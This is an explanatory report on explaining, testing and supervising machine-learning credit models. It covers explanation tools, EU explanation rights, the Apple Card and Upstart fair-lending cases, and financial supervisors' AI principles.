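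A model with two factors has four combinations to evaluate, but one with twenty has more than a million, and models such as Upstart's use far more than twenty. Software therefore uses the model's structure to shorten the calculation, or estimates the answer from a sample of the combinations.

Mixing facts from two people also creates implausible applicants, such as someone with a $20,000 income and a millionaire's mortgage payments. The training data contains no such borrower, so the model's forecast for that person may be meaningless, but the calculation still gives it full weight.

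Similar variables can also hide an important reason for a refusal. Suppose a model counts missed payments over one year and over two years, and these variables receive 4 points each while card use receives 5. A lender that ranks the variables separately would put card use first, although missed payments together account for 8 points. Grouping related variables before ranking them solves this problem, but someone has to decide which variables belong together.

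### Testing the tools

FinRegLab tested explanation tools with Laura Blattner and Jann Spiess of Stanford's business school in *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (2022). The researchers used credit bureau data to build lending models ranging from logistic regression to more complex machine learning. They evaluated proprietary tools from seven technology companies and several open-source tools. One question was whether the tools could supply the reasons for an adverse action notice.

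The researchers examined whether the factors a tool named really drove the model's decision (fidelity) and whether its reasons were consistent and usable. Some tools reliably identified important factors, even in complex models. But no tool was best for every purpose, and different tools could give different reasons for the same refusal.

These results weaken the view that a complex model is necessarily too opaque for a lawful notice. They also support the CFPB's insistence in 2022 that lenders validate their explanations, since a lender might have chosen a poor tool. Disagreement between tools is harder to interpret, because one of them may be wrong or they may be comparing the applicant with different people, as in the two-factor example.

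### Faithful reasons and helpful ones

A reason can be faithful to the model without helping the applicant much. Suppose the lender in the invented case approves anyone with a forecast of 18% or less. If the applicant reduced their card use to the first reference applicant's level, the forecast would fall from 22% to 14% and they would get the loan. But an applicant given the second explanation would see income as the main reason and might reasonably conclude that card use hardly mattered. They would then try to earn more, which is usually much harder than paying down a card.

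Advice can also help applicants without reflecting why the model rejected them. A lender could tell every rejected applicant to pay their bills on time and borrow less on their cards, and most would benefit. But if the model had rejected someone because of their profession, giving this advice as the reason would violate ECOA.

US law mainly requires lenders to state their actual reasons for refusing credit. Congress hoped that applicants would use the notice to improve their credit, but a lender can comply by giving a reason that the applicant can neither change nor understand. Even an accurate notice cannot show whether the model rejects one group more often than another, because that requires comparing many applicants.

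In 2017, Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed a more practical kind of explanation, the *counterfactual*. It tells the applicant what would have had to be different for the lender to approve the loan. For example, the lender could write that it would have approved the application if the applicant had used no more than a stated percentage of their card limit.

Counterfactuals also have limits. Several may be true at once, since a higher income would also have been enough here, so the lender has to decide which to mention. A refused applicant may spend a year paying down debt and then find that the lender has replaced the model. And a counterfactual describes a change that would alter the forecast, but that change may not make the person more likely to repay.

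### The European dispute over a right to explanation

European lawyers argued about whether people had a right to an explanation at all. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, restricts fully automated decisions that significantly affect a person. It also entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions.

In 2016 Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman, both at Oxford, argued that the GDPR would effectively create a "right to explanation". They thought an adequate explanation would at least describe how a model's inputs related to its predictions, so that a person could learn, for example, which factors mattered most. They expected this to be difficult for complex models and saw it as a reason to develop algorithms that people could interpret.

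Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi disagreed in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist* (2017). They distinguished an account of how a system works in general from an explanation of a particular decision. The European Parliament had wanted to put explanations of particular decisions in the GDPR's binding text, but the final version explicitly mentions them only in a recital. Recitals are introductory passages that help courts interpret a law but do not bind anyone.

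The three read the binding articles as giving less. Some require a company to inform people when it collects their data, before there is any decision to explain. Article 15 lets people ask for information later, but it uses almost the same wording, so the three read it as covering only how the system works in general. They also warned that companies might escape the rules on automated decisions by giving a person a minor role in the process. They recommended changes to the law to close these gaps.

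The EU's Court of Justice has since sided with the people seeking explanations. In December 2023 it ruled on a case involving SCHUFA, a German credit agency that had refused to reveal how it weighted the data behind a loan applicant's score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and the bank made the decision. The court held that producing a score is an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. Otherwise the applicant could be left without an explanation, because the agency would not have to give one and the bank did not know how the score worked.

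In February 2025, the court ruled on a case in which a mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. It held that Article 15 entitles a person to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data to reach the result. The explanation must be intelligible, so a company can't satisfy this by handing over a formula or describing every step of the algorithm. If the company claims that the information is a trade secret, it must give the information to a regulator or court, which weighs the competing interests.

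This ruling largely vindicates Goodman and Flaxman's conclusion, though not every step of their argument. It also rejects the narrow reading of Article 15 that Wachter and her co-authors had defended. The court suggested that a company might tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. This resembles the counterfactuals proposed in 2017, but the similarity alone does not show that the court took the idea from there.

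Article 86 of the EU's AI Act of 2024 adds another right. If a decision made using a high-risk AI system significantly affects someone, and they believe it harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. High-risk systems include those that assess people's creditworthiness, but not those that detect financial fraud.

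Article 86 of the EU AI Act covers decisions based on a system's output even when a person makes the final decision, which closes the gap that worried Wachter and her co-authors. It applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. European applicants generally have to ask for these explanations, whereas a US lender must send its reasons, or tell the applicant how to get them, without being asked.

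### Accepting less explanation for better performance

In September 2025 the BIS's Financial Stability Institute considered whether supervisors should relax their own demands for explainability. *Managing explanations* (2025) lists inaccuracy, instability and misleading explanations as the main weaknesses of explanation tools. An unstable tool might give different reasons to two almost identical applicants.

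Many supervisors' guidelines on model risk implicitly require explainability, because a bank can hardly document a model, validate it or have it independently reviewed if nobody can describe how it works. The institute's paper concludes that banks would find it challenging to meet such provisions with complex models, particularly those from an outside supplier.

The paper proposes recognising a trade-off between explainability and performance. Supervisors could allow a complex model with limited explainability if it performed better than the alternatives and the firm had adequate safeguards. The argument is strongest where the gain in performance is large and easy to measure, as in fraud detection. It is weaker for credit, where reported gains vary widely and may disappear in a recession.

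The paper is more cautious about models that determine a bank's regulatory capital, the minimum it must hold against losses. Supervisors might confine complex models to certain types of risk or loan, or impose an *output floor*. Suppose the standard formula requires €100 million of capital and the bank's model estimates €60 million. With a floor of 72.5% of the standard requirement, the level in the Basel Committee's standards, the bank would have to hold at least €72.5 million.

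A floor, like a position limit on a trading program, limits the damage from a bad model without requiring anyone to understand it. It does not explain to a rejected applicant what happened in their own case. The paper's proposal also concerns how supervisors manage model risk and would not change the laws on adverse action notices. A bank could satisfy a supervisor who accepted the trade-off and still break US law by sending a borrower the wrong reasons.

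## The Apple Card investigation and discrimination by proxy

Usually only a lender and its supervisors can see enough applications to tell whether the lender refuses women more often than men. New York's financial regulator checked this for the Apple Card after a customer complained on Twitter about his wife's credit limit.

### The complaints and the investigation

Apple and Goldman Sachs launched the Apple Card in August 2019. Apple advertised the credit card as "created by Apple, not a bank", but Goldman decided who got one and on what terms. On 7 November the software developer David Heinemeier Hansson tweeted that "Apple's black box algorithm" had given him 20 times his wife's credit limit. He added that they filed joint tax returns and lived in a community-property state (Engadget, *New York investigates claims of sexism in Apple Card credit limits*, 2019). Spouses in such states generally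 share ownership of what they earn during the marriage. His wife, Jamie Heinemeier Hansson, had the higher credit score, according to The Washington Post's *Apple Card algorithm sparks gender bias allegations against Goldman Sachs* (2019). She wrote in *About the Apple Card* (2019) that the card's representatives had told her, "It's just the algorithm."

Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak reported a similar gap between his credit limit and his wife's. Goldman denied considering gender, but within days it raised both women's limits to match their husbands'.

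The New York State Department of Financial Services investigated for sixteen months and then published its *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021). The department looked for two kinds of discrimination. *Disparate treatment* is the intentional use of a forbidden characteristic, such as sex, in a lending decision. *Disparate impact* is the unequal effect of a neutral practice on a protected group, which can be unlawful even if the lender intended no harm.

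The department read several thousand pages of records, interviewed people who had complained and obtained Goldman's data on nearly 400,000 New York applicants, from the card's launch to the first complaints. It analysed the data with regression, which estimates how far two groups' results differ once the analyst allows for other differences between them. The department did not publish its equation, but a simple one for credit limits would be

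limit = b₀ + b₁ × (1 if the applicant is a woman, otherwise 0) + b₂ × income + b₃ × credit score + …

If b₁ is close to zero, women get about the same limits as men with the same income and credit score. The department found that women and men with equivalent credit characteristics had similar outcomes, and found no evidence of either kind of unlawful discrimination.

Goldman could also explain its decision on everyone who had complained to the department, using factors such as income, debts and missed payments. Many of the couples had assumed that sharing their finances entitled them to equal terms, but one spouse might be named on the mortgage and hold several cards while the other had only one card. Goldman did not let customers add a spouse as an authorized user, so each had to apply alone.

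The department was more critical of how Goldman had treated its customers. It noted that lenders don't have to explain the credit limit they set for someone they accept. But Goldman made dissatisfied cardholders wait six months before they could appeal, and it seemed unprepared for the model's decisions to surprise people. The department partly blamed internal deadlines for the launch. Goldman had evidently been able to explain its "black box" model all along, but it hadn't set up a way to do so for customers.

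Goldman dropped the waiting period in November 2019, and Apple's website later described the data used in credit decisions. In June 2020 the companies also began giving some rejected applicants a list of steps that would earn them a card. By March 2021 more than 70,000 people had enrolled and nearly 5,000 had succeeded.

### What the regression could not detect

Suppose a lender tests a model on 200,000 past borrowers, half of them women, whose loans have all ended. The model's inputs don't include sex. It would approve 80% of people with long credit histories and 40% of people with short ones. Half of the men have long histories, but only a fifth of the women do. These figures are invented.

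| Credit history | Men approved | Women approved | Women's rate ÷ men's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 80% | 80% | 1.00 |
| Short | 40% | 40% | 1.00 |
| All borrowers | 60% | 48% | 0.80 |

An analyst who controls for credit history finds no difference between the approval rates of women and men. Without that control, women are approved only 0.80 times as often as men, a figure known as the *adverse impact ratio*. Both findings are correct, but only the one without the control measures the effect of relying on credit history.

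A regression that controls for everything the model uses will almost inevitably find no difference between men and women, because a model without sex as an input gives the same result for any two people with identical inputs. Such a regression can detect employees overruling the model in favor of men, or a hidden use of sex, but not a neutral input that puts women at a disadvantage. The department did not publish its control variables or say how it determined applicants' sex, so outsiders can't judge how thoroughly it tested for disparate impact.

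The department also did not report any search for an equally good model with a smaller gap, and its data covered only people who had applied. If a lender's advertising mostly reaches men, the women who do apply may be unusually creditworthy, which would make their results look reassuring.

The department described part of this problem in its discussion of credit scores. Payday lenders, which make small, expensive loans, do not usually tell credit bureaus when a customer repays, but unpaid loans often appear on credit reports. A customer without access to a bank can therefore damage their score by defaulting on these loans but can't improve it by repaying them. The department acknowledged that lawful scoring can carry past discrimination forward in this way, and that lenders then develop and test new models on the same records.

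### How other data can stand in for sex or race

Removing sex from the data leaves in other variables that correlate with it. Suppose 11% of men and 5% of women default, and shopping at a particular fishing-tackle shop makes no difference to either figure. Five sixths of the shop's customers are men, compared with one sixth of other borrowers. Then 10% of the shop's customers will default, compared with 6% of other borrowers. An algorithm trained without data on sex will use shopping there as a predictor of default, and will rate a woman who shops there as a higher risk.

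The shop is a *close proxy*, a variable that predicts repayment solely or largely because it is correlated with a protected characteristic. An analyst who looked at men and women separately would find that the shop did not predict repayment. Lawyers have generally treated the use of a close proxy as disparate treatment, much as if the lender had used sex itself.

Credit history is a harder case because it probably helps predict repayment within each sex. That means it is not a close proxy for sex, but it can still reflect past discrimination. Until the 1970s, US lenders typically expected a woman to find a man to co-sign her loan. Even now, when a couple puts only one name on a mortgage, the other spouse is left with less credit history. A lender that relies on such a variable may face a serious claim of disparate impact but none of disparate treatment.

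A learned model can also build a proxy from several harmless variables. A postcode or a type of phone may reveal little alone, but a model with many decision trees can combine them. Testing each input separately would miss the proxy.

### Upstart and its monitor

The lender Upstart gave outsiders a closer look at its model than Goldman did. In 2017 it asked the CFPB for a *no-action letter*, in which an agency's staff indicate that they do not plan enforcement over a described practice. Such a letter lowers a company's legal risk but does not certify that its model is fair. Upstart hoped that unusual data, including education, would help people with short credit histories. The bureau issued the letter, and Federal Reserve staff still included it when they discussed machine learning in the Chicago Fed's *Recent fair lending developments* (2019).

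In February 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, a campaign group, argued that Upstart charged graduates of historically Black and Hispanic-serving colleges more than similar borrowers from other colleges. Upstart disputed this, but it switched from grouping colleges by average admission test scores to grouping them by graduates' incomes. It also adjusted the incomes so that the average for colleges where one racial minority predominated matched the average for the rest.

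The company then agreed with the center and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights organisation, to let the law firm Relman Colfax test its model. The agreement, published by the NAACP Legal Defense Fund (2020), required the firm to look for adverse impact and for less discriminatory practices that kept the model's predictiveness. The parties later disagreed about how much predictiveness a replacement had to keep.

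Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network’s Lending Model* (2024), the last of four public reports, found no evidence that individual variables acted as close proxies for race, national origin, sex or age. Some variables could predict whether a borrower was 62 or older, but their predictive value did not seem to come mainly from age. The monitor cautioned that its method did not cover proxies the model might form by combining variables.

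The monitor, Relman Colfax, did find that Upstart's model approved Black applicants significantly less often than white ones. The firm measured this gap without controlling for creditworthiness, so its method was closer to the bottom row of the table than to New York's comparison of equivalent applicants. The same model could pass New York's test and still show a large gap in the monitor's. Because the uncontrolled comparison also reflects real differences in the risk of default, the monitor treated the gap as grounds for further investigation and not as proof of a violation.

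### How much accuracy should a lender give up?

The monitor applied disparate impact law in three steps. The first is to determine whether the model disproportionately harms a protected group. If it does, the lender must show that the model serves a legitimate business need, such as predicting default. Even then, the model is unlawful if a less discriminatory alternative would serve that need.

Looking for an alternative means building many models and comparing them. The monitor varied the algorithm's settings and the combination of variables, and recorded each model's accuracy and the gap between groups. Upstart later adopted *adversarial debiasing*, in which a second model analyses disparities in the lending model's results and feeds back corrections during development.

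In the invented example, the lender builds a second model that relies less on credit history and more on bank account records. The second model approves as many people in total as the first.

| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Men approved | 60% | 56% |
| Women approved | 48% | 52% |
| Adverse impact ratio | 0.80 | 0.93 |
| Loans approved | 108,000 | 108,000 |
| Approved borrowers who default | 5.0% | 5.1% |

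As a rule of thumb, US employment regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.80 as a warning sign. The first model narrowly meets that standard. Relman Colfax chose a stricter threshold of 0.90 for Upstart, which only the second model meets. Upstart agreed to look for alternatives when the ratio was below 0.90, but it reserved its new debiasing method mainly for ratios below 0.80, citing the cost.

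The second model would approve 4,000 more women and 4,000 fewer men, and 108 more borrowers would default. If each default cost the lender $5,000, the change would cost $5 per loan. Whether the law requires the lender to accept that cost depends on when two models count as equally good.

The monitor proposed estimating the range in which the existing model was likely to perform and accepting any alternative that performed within it. With 108,000 loans, a model with a true default rate of 5.0% would usually produce a measured rate between about 4.87% and 5.13%. The second model's 5.1% falls in that range, so under this proposal the lender should adopt it.

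Upstart wanted to measure the difference between the two models directly. Suppose they agree on 104,000 of the loans. Any difference in defaults then comes from 4,000 men whom only the first model accepts and 4,000 women whom only the second accepts. If 400 of those men and 508 of those women default, the second model has 108 more defaults, and chance would rarely produce a gap larger than about 56. The second model is therefore measurably worse, and under Upstart's approach the lender could keep the first.

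Upstart's method is the better way to determine which model is more accurate. But a large enough sample will reveal differences too small to matter in practice, and the existing model usually wins because its developers built it to maximise that measure of accuracy. Relman Colfax warned that a lender insisting on equal accuracy would rarely if ever adopt an alternative, which would reduce its testing to "window-dressing". The monitor's approach is also incomplete, because a range based on sampling error narrows as data accumulate. With four times as many loans, it would exclude the second model too.

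Some lenders avoid this by setting a tolerance in advance. If they would keep using a model whose performance fell by 5% between development and later validation, they accept an alternative that performs up to 5% worse. The second model passes this test because its default rate is only 2% higher than the first model's. This approach seems the most practical of the three because it applies a standard the lender already uses for its own models, though a lender could still choose a tolerance that suits it.

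Upstart answered that, unlike an ordinary lender, it sold predictions to banks and investors, who might take their money elsewhere if the predictions got worse. It also had to forecast early repayment, which deprives investors of interest. The monitor found that one possible alternative model was practically indistinguishable from Upstart's at predicting default alone, so the disagreement was partly about whether accuracy on early repayment justified refusing more Black applicants.

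Neither side persuaded the other. The monitor accepted that a court might agree with Upstart, or might instead require a lender to give up more accuracy than the monitor had asked for. Upstart had also updated its model before the monitor finished testing the alternative, so there was no longer a particular model to adopt. Upstart adopted nearly all of the other recommendations. It also proposed a program of cheaper loans for disadvantaged groups, but the monitor and the two campaign groups declined to work on it.

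### The retreat from disparate impact

The monitor had hoped federal agencies would explain what they expected of a search for alternatives, but the agencies instead stopped enforcing disparate impact. On 23 April 2025 President Trump ordered them to remove it from their guidance, regulations and enforcement. The OCC dropped its references to disparate impact that July and the FDIC updated its examination manual in August, according to a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee.

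The CFPB followed in April 2026 by amending Regulation B to state that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not provide for an "effects test." Since 1977, the regulation had cited Congress's intention that such a test should apply to credit. The law firm Orrick (2026) reported that the CFPB received about 64,500 comments on the amendments, most of them opposed.

The new text still covers some proxies. NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* quotes the official interpretation, which prohibits neutral criteria only if a lender designed or applied them "with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging individuals" based on protected characteristics. A manager who chooses the tackle shop as a criterion to lower men's scores breaks the rule. If a model learns to use the shop on its own, it is hard to say whose intention counts, and a lender that never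 tests its model may face less legal risk than one that tests it, discovers the proxy and keeps it.

Two groups have sued over the rule. The first, led by the National Fair Housing Alliance, sued in May 2026 but did not ask the court to suspend the rule, so it is in force. According to the law blog Consumer Finance Monitor, the parties will file arguments until 12 January 2027, and the Supreme Court may well side with the CFPB in the end. In *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, Rouzer (2026) announced that the National Urban League and a Massachusetts community development association had filed the second case in October.

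Some defenders of disparate impact also earn money from it. BLDS, a consultancy that worked on the Upstart monitorship, is a plaintiff in the first case, and Relman Colfax is among the plaintiffs' lawyers. National Mortgage News' *CFPB sued over new rule that would weaken fair-lending laws* reports that BLDS and another plaintiff, the software firm SolasAI, expect less demand for their services under the new rule. They are probably right, which is some evidence that lenders tested their models because the law required it.

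The Supreme Court held in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act covers disparate impact, so mortgage borrowers can still bring such claims. Credit card customers can't use that act and depend on state law. On the day the CFPB issued its rule, NYDFS, which had investigated the Apple Card, reminded New York lenders that disparate impact may still be unlawful there, according to Orrick's *NYDFS reiterates companies’ fair lending obligations under state banking laws* (2026). If the Apple Card were investigated again, investigators could therefore still consider both intentional discrimination and disparate impact under New York law, but only intentional discrimination under the revised federal rule.

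Lenders are also contesting state rules. The Mortgage Bankers Association sued over New Jersey's disparate-impact rule, arguing that it pushes lenders towards race-conscious choices that federal law forbids (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*). The invented lender faces a similar objection. Neither of its models uses sex, but it would choose the second because more women get loans under it.

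### Credit scoring under the EU AI Act

The European Union has slowly moved the other way. Its AI Act classifies credit-scoring systems as high-risk and requires their developers to examine the training data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, document the system and make human oversight possible. Before first using such a system, a lender must assess its likely effect on people's fundamental rights. The act sets no minimum approval ratio and does not specify how much accuracy a lender should give up for a fairer model, so a dispute like the one between Upstart and its monitor could easily arise in Europe.

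These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) came into force a week earlier and postponed them. The new date for credit assessment systems is 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. For high-risk AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, it is 2 August 2028, according to the leasing industry's association Leaseurope.

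The same amending regulation widens the legal basis for using personal data to detect bias, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). This makes it easier for lenders to test for gaps between ethnic groups, which they can't measure without knowing or estimating people's ethnicity. EU data protection law tightly restricts the use of that information.

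## Supervisors' AI principles from Singapore to London, 2018 to 2021

Fair lending law deals with one kind of harm. From 2018, financial supervisors in Asia and Europe published broader principles, meant to cover almost anything a firm might do with a machine learning model. None had the force of law, and they agree on so much that readers can easily miss what each authority added. They also left open who should answer for a model's mistakes and whether that person could have prevented them.

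### A right of appeal in Singapore

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, published its FEAT principles (fairness, ethics, accountability and transparency) on 12 November 2018. *Meet FEAT* (2018), a note by the law firm Cleary Gottlieb, describes them as probably the first AI guidelines from any central bank or financial regulator.

All fourteen principles appear on one page of FIGI's *Big data, machine learning, consumer protection and privacy*, a report from an international programme on access to financial services. Under them, a firm should not systematically disadvantage a group unless it can justify doing so, and it should justify any use of personal attributes. It should hold decisions made with AI to at least the ethical standards it sets for its staff. It is accountable for models it buys as well as those it builds.

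MAS's most distinctive demand was for what it called external accountability. Customers should be able to ask about a decision, appeal against it and have it reviewed, and the reviewer should consider any relevant new information that the firm can verify. If a model rejected a freelance designer for irregular income, for example, she could send in three years of tax returns. A US adverse action notice would give her the lender's reasons for refusing her but would not entitle her to a second decision.

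MAS left firms to work out most of the details. PwC's *Building Trust in AI and Data Analytics* (2018) pointed out that the principles don't define "justified" and offer very little guidance on how thorough a review should be or when an appeal should succeed. PwC was advertising its help with such matters, but the gaps are real. For example, a bank could have a clerk rerun the same model and count that as a review.

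MAS has since moved towards more formal guidance. It consulted on guidelines for AI risk management in November 2025 and published a toolkit in March 2026, according to Hogan Lovells' *From principles to practice*. Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* reports that MAS issued the guidelines on 7 October 2026. The oversight provisions take effect a year later, and those on model life cycle controls in October 2028. The guidelines apply to all financial institutions and cover generative AI.

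### A named director in the Netherlands

The Dutch central bank, De Nederlandsche Bank (DNB), published *General principles for the use of Artificial Intelligence in the financial sector* in July 2019. The document groups seventeen principles under soundness, accountability, fairness, ethics, skills and transparency. DNB credited Singapore's FEAT principles in a footnote as a partial inspiration and reused some of their wording. Both supervisors tell firms to take into account "verified and relevant supplementary data" from customers when reviewing a decision.

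DNB is mainly a prudential supervisor, and it put soundness first. It wanted firms to regularly compare the results of important AI models with those of conventional ones. Where appropriate, they should set upper and lower bounds on a model's output, or pass unusual cases to an expert. They should also write down in advance the circumstances in which they would stop using a model.

DNB's firmest demand was that one or more board members take final accountability for AI, including AI from outside suppliers. Neither a model's complexity nor reliance on a supplier could reduce the firm's accountability. DNB allowed firms to choose accuracy over explainability if they documented their reasons and someone sufficiently senior approved. How much a firm had to do depended on how important the model was and whether it only described something or made decisions automatically.

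DNB also looked further ahead than most supervisors. It raised the possibility that AI might outperform people in trading, banking and insurance "perhaps sooner than we think", and that strong operational controls could become more important than capital and liquidity buffers. None of its seventeen principles deals specifically with AI that outperforms people.

### A way back in Hong Kong

The Hong Kong Monetary Authority (HKMA), which supervises the territory's banks, sent its *High-level Principles on Artificial Intelligence* to their chief executives on 1 November 2019. The HKMA considered "similar principles formulated by leading overseas authorities" when it wrote the twelve principles. It did not name those authorities, so Singapore's influence is likely but unproven.

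The best-known phrase in the circular is "no black-box excuse", but the circular only requires an explanation appropriate to the importance of the application. The HKMA was more specific about failure. It warned that even the most robust AI might produce unintended outcomes, so banks should be able to suspend it promptly and fall back on people or conventional processes.

This resembles the kill switches in trading rules but adds to them, because a trading firm can often just stop, whereas a bank that suspends its credit model still has applicants waiting. If the bank has dismissed its underwriters, it may be unable to suspend the model. French supervisors noted the following year that falling back is simple when AI has replaced one separable step in a process, and much harder when the firm has rebuilt the process around it.

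In November 2024, the HKMA still referred banks to the principles for managing the risks of generative AI, though it planned to update them (HKMA, 2024).

### Four levels of explanation in France

The ACPR, which supervises French banks and insurers, gave the most detailed account of what an explanation should contain. Its staff had worked with a few volunteer firms since 2019, sometimes reviewing their code and models. In *Governance of Artificial Intelligence in Finance*, Dupont, Fliche and Yang (2020) drew on this work to propose judging a model on its data management, performance, stability and explainability. They warned that a firm usually can't maximise all four at once.

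For explainability they devised a scale with four levels. A model that fills in a home insurance quote before the customer has answered every question can illustrate them:

- Level 1, *observation*, covers what the model is for and how its output varies with its inputs. An information sheet might list the facts it uses and the kinds of cover it can suggest.
- Level 2, *justification*, gives the reason for a result. The insurer might tell a customer that it included theft cover because she lives on the ground floor, and that it would have left this out for a flat on the fourth.
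- Level 3, *approximation*, describes how the model works, usually by inference. An analyst would study the model's structure and apply explanation tools such as SHAP.
- Level 4, *replication*, is meant to prove that the model works correctly. It requires a line-by-line review of the code and a full examination of the data and the model's parameters.

The levels apply to explanations, not models. A small decision tree is simple enough for a level 4 explanation that follows every branch, but the firm might tell a customer only that it uses a decision tree with certain inputs, which is level 1. That may be all the customer needs, or all the firm can safely disclose, for instance when it uses the tree to detect fraud.

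The right level depends on who will receive the explanation and what could go wrong. Dupont and his co-authors suggested levels for four uses:

| Use of the model | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposing compensation for an insurance claim | Customer | Internal control | Auditor | |
| Filling in an insurance quote | | Customer | Internal control or internal auditor | |
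| Calculating a solvency margin | | Board and senior management | | Validation team |
| Raising alerts for freezing assets | Compliance analyst | Internal control | Auditor | |

The customer gets more explanation for a quote than for a compensation offer because insurers have a legal duty to inform people about what they are buying. More surprisingly, in the row on solvency, which concerns the capital a firm needs to survive losses, the directors who approve the model receive a level 2 explanation, while the validators receive level 4. This is sensible, since few directors could use a line-by-line code review, but it means that directors have final responsibility for the model and must trust others who understand it.

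Firms objected most to level 4, replication. Prenio and Yong, who followed the French consultation, reported that some firms considered it unachievable. Treating replication as the deepest kind of explanation is also odd, because a validator could verify every line of code and reproduce every output of a model with a million parameters and still be unable to explain why it rejects certain people.

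The French paper is more practical on audits. It recommends that auditors read the code and data but also test the model from outside, comparing it with their own benchmark data and their own "challenger" model. Télécom Paris' *The ACPR's guidelines on explainability* praised challengers as an innovative way to examine opaque models. SR 11-7 had already recommended such comparisons, but under that guidance the bank chose the rival model. An auditor's challenger is harder for a firm to influence, but the supervisor has to employ data scientists who can build it.

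### Germany, insurance and securities markets

BaFin, the German supervisor, published its principles in June 2021. The sixteen-page document builds on a 2018 study and a public consultation, according to Finextra's *BaFin sets out supervisory principles for big data and AI*. BaFin applied the principles to the whole decision-making process, not only the algorithm, and wanted employees to be sufficiently involved in interpreting and using the results. A credit score can be accurate and still lead to bad decisions if the bank sets the wrong cut-off or applies the score to the wrong product.

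The European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority (EIOPA) published principles for insurers in the same month. As Prenio and Yong describe them, the most demanding is that the factors an insurer uses to set prices should have a causal link to risk as well as a correlation with it. Mileage would easily meet this standard, because someone who drives more has more chances to crash. A customer's email provider might predict claims just as well, but an insurer would struggle to explain how it causes them.

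Learned models find only correlations, so this principle would exclude much of what makes them attractive. It is also stricter than US credit law, which doesn't require a lender to explain why a factor matters. But an inventive analyst could still supply a causal story, for example that people who change email provider are better organised and therefore lock their doors.

In 2021 EIOPA also wanted insurers to prefer explainable algorithms for high-impact uses, even if they performed worse. Where no explainable algorithm could do the job, as with analysing photographs of damaged cars, insurers could compensate with other measures, such as closer human oversight. In 2025 the BIS's Financial Stability Institute instead proposed letting supervisors accept less explainability in exchange for better performance.

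The International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), whose members regulate securities markets, followed in September 2021 with guidance on the use of AI by brokers and asset managers. It recommended that regulators require firms to designate senior managers to oversee AI from development to monitoring, and that someone senior with the relevant knowledge approve a model's first use and any substantial update. IOSCO was unusually specific about suppliers and wanted their contracts to include performance indicators and remedies for poor performance. A small asset manager may struggle to get such terms from a large technology company.

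### What the texts had in common

Prenio and Yong published their BIS study, *Humans keeping AI in check*, in August 2021, just before the IOSCO guidance came out. They compared documents from nine jurisdictions and interviewed officials from four authorities. They found five common principles, and each added something to what supervisors already expected of older models.

| Principle | What supervisors already expected | What they added or stressed for AI |
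|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Validation, accuracy measures, good data | Avoiding harm to customers from inaccurate decisions |
| Accountability | Responsibility of the board and senior management | Human involvement, and ways for customers to challenge decisions |
| Transparency | Explanation and documentation within the firm | Telling customers how the firm uses AI and their data |
| Fairness | Seldom explicit | Preventing discriminatory results |
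| Ethics | General codes of conduct | Avoiding other harm, such as the use of illegally obtained data |

The agreement on five themes partly reflects how the principles were classified. The authorities used different headings, and Prenio and Yong acknowledged that they used their own judgement to group them. The authorities also didn't reach their conclusions independently, since DNB drew on Singapore's work and Hong Kong consulted unnamed foreign principles. The recurrence of the five themes therefore shows that supervisors found them acceptable, but it is weaker evidence that they are the right ones.

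Agreement is weakest on fairness. Most of the texts tell firms to prevent bias but do not define fairness, for which researchers have proposed more than twenty mathematical definitions. Some supervisors let each firm choose its own definition, much as it decides how much risk to take. DNB required firms to make their definition measurable, for example as the rate of false alarms in each group, and to document the trade-offs, but a firm could still choose a definition it already met.

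Prenio and Yong also proposed stricter treatment for models that could do more damage. Conduct supervisors would examine a model that assesses borrowers more closely than a customer service chatbot, and prudential supervisors would concentrate on models that calculate capital. This would spare firms some paperwork, but a minor tool can become important without anyone reclassifying it, for example if staff start relying on a chatbot's answers to decide complaints.

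### Answering for a machine in London

James Proudman, who oversaw the supervision of British banks at the Bank of England, argued for holding people accountable in his June 2019 speech *Managing Machines* (Proudman, 2019). He began with the example of a large technology company that had built a model to rate job applicants from one to five stars. The model had learned from ten years of CVs, mostly from men. It marked down CVs containing the word "women's" and graduates of two women's colleges, and the company took up to a year to notice.

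Proudman wanted boards to concentrate on data, people's incentives and the risks of switching to AI. His point about incentives is the most original. When a manager tells an employee to do something unethical, the employee can refuse or report it, so two people have to fail before harm occurs. Proudman called this a "double-lock" and noted that machines do not provide one. Responsibility therefore moves up to the board and down to the junior technical staff who build the model, while the judgement of middle managers may count for less.

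He also expected that it would be hard to decide who was at fault when a model bought from a supplier went wrong, because the cause might be poor design by the supplier or poor use by the bank. Two years later, Prenio and Yong raised a similar problem, asking whether the developer, the head of the credit department or the chief executive is responsible if a model systematically refuses loans to Black applicants in one postcode.

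The United Kingdom already had a legal mechanism for holding individual managers responsible. The Senior Managers Regime, which began for banks in March 2016, grew out of public anger that few senior bankers had faced consequences for the 2008 financial crisis. Regulators approve the people in a firm's top posts, and each has a written statement of their responsibilities. If the firm breaks a rule in a manager's area, regulators can penalise the manager personally, but they must show that the manager did not take reasonable steps to prevent the breach.

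### Can a manager answer for a model nobody understands?

Proudman asked what "reasonable steps" would mean when machines make decisions and change over time, but did not answer. Part of the answer follows from the wording, which makes the test what the manager did rather than whether they could explain each output. A manager who cannot follow a model's reasoning can still insist on independent validation, limit what the model may decide, monitor the results and keep a fallback ready.

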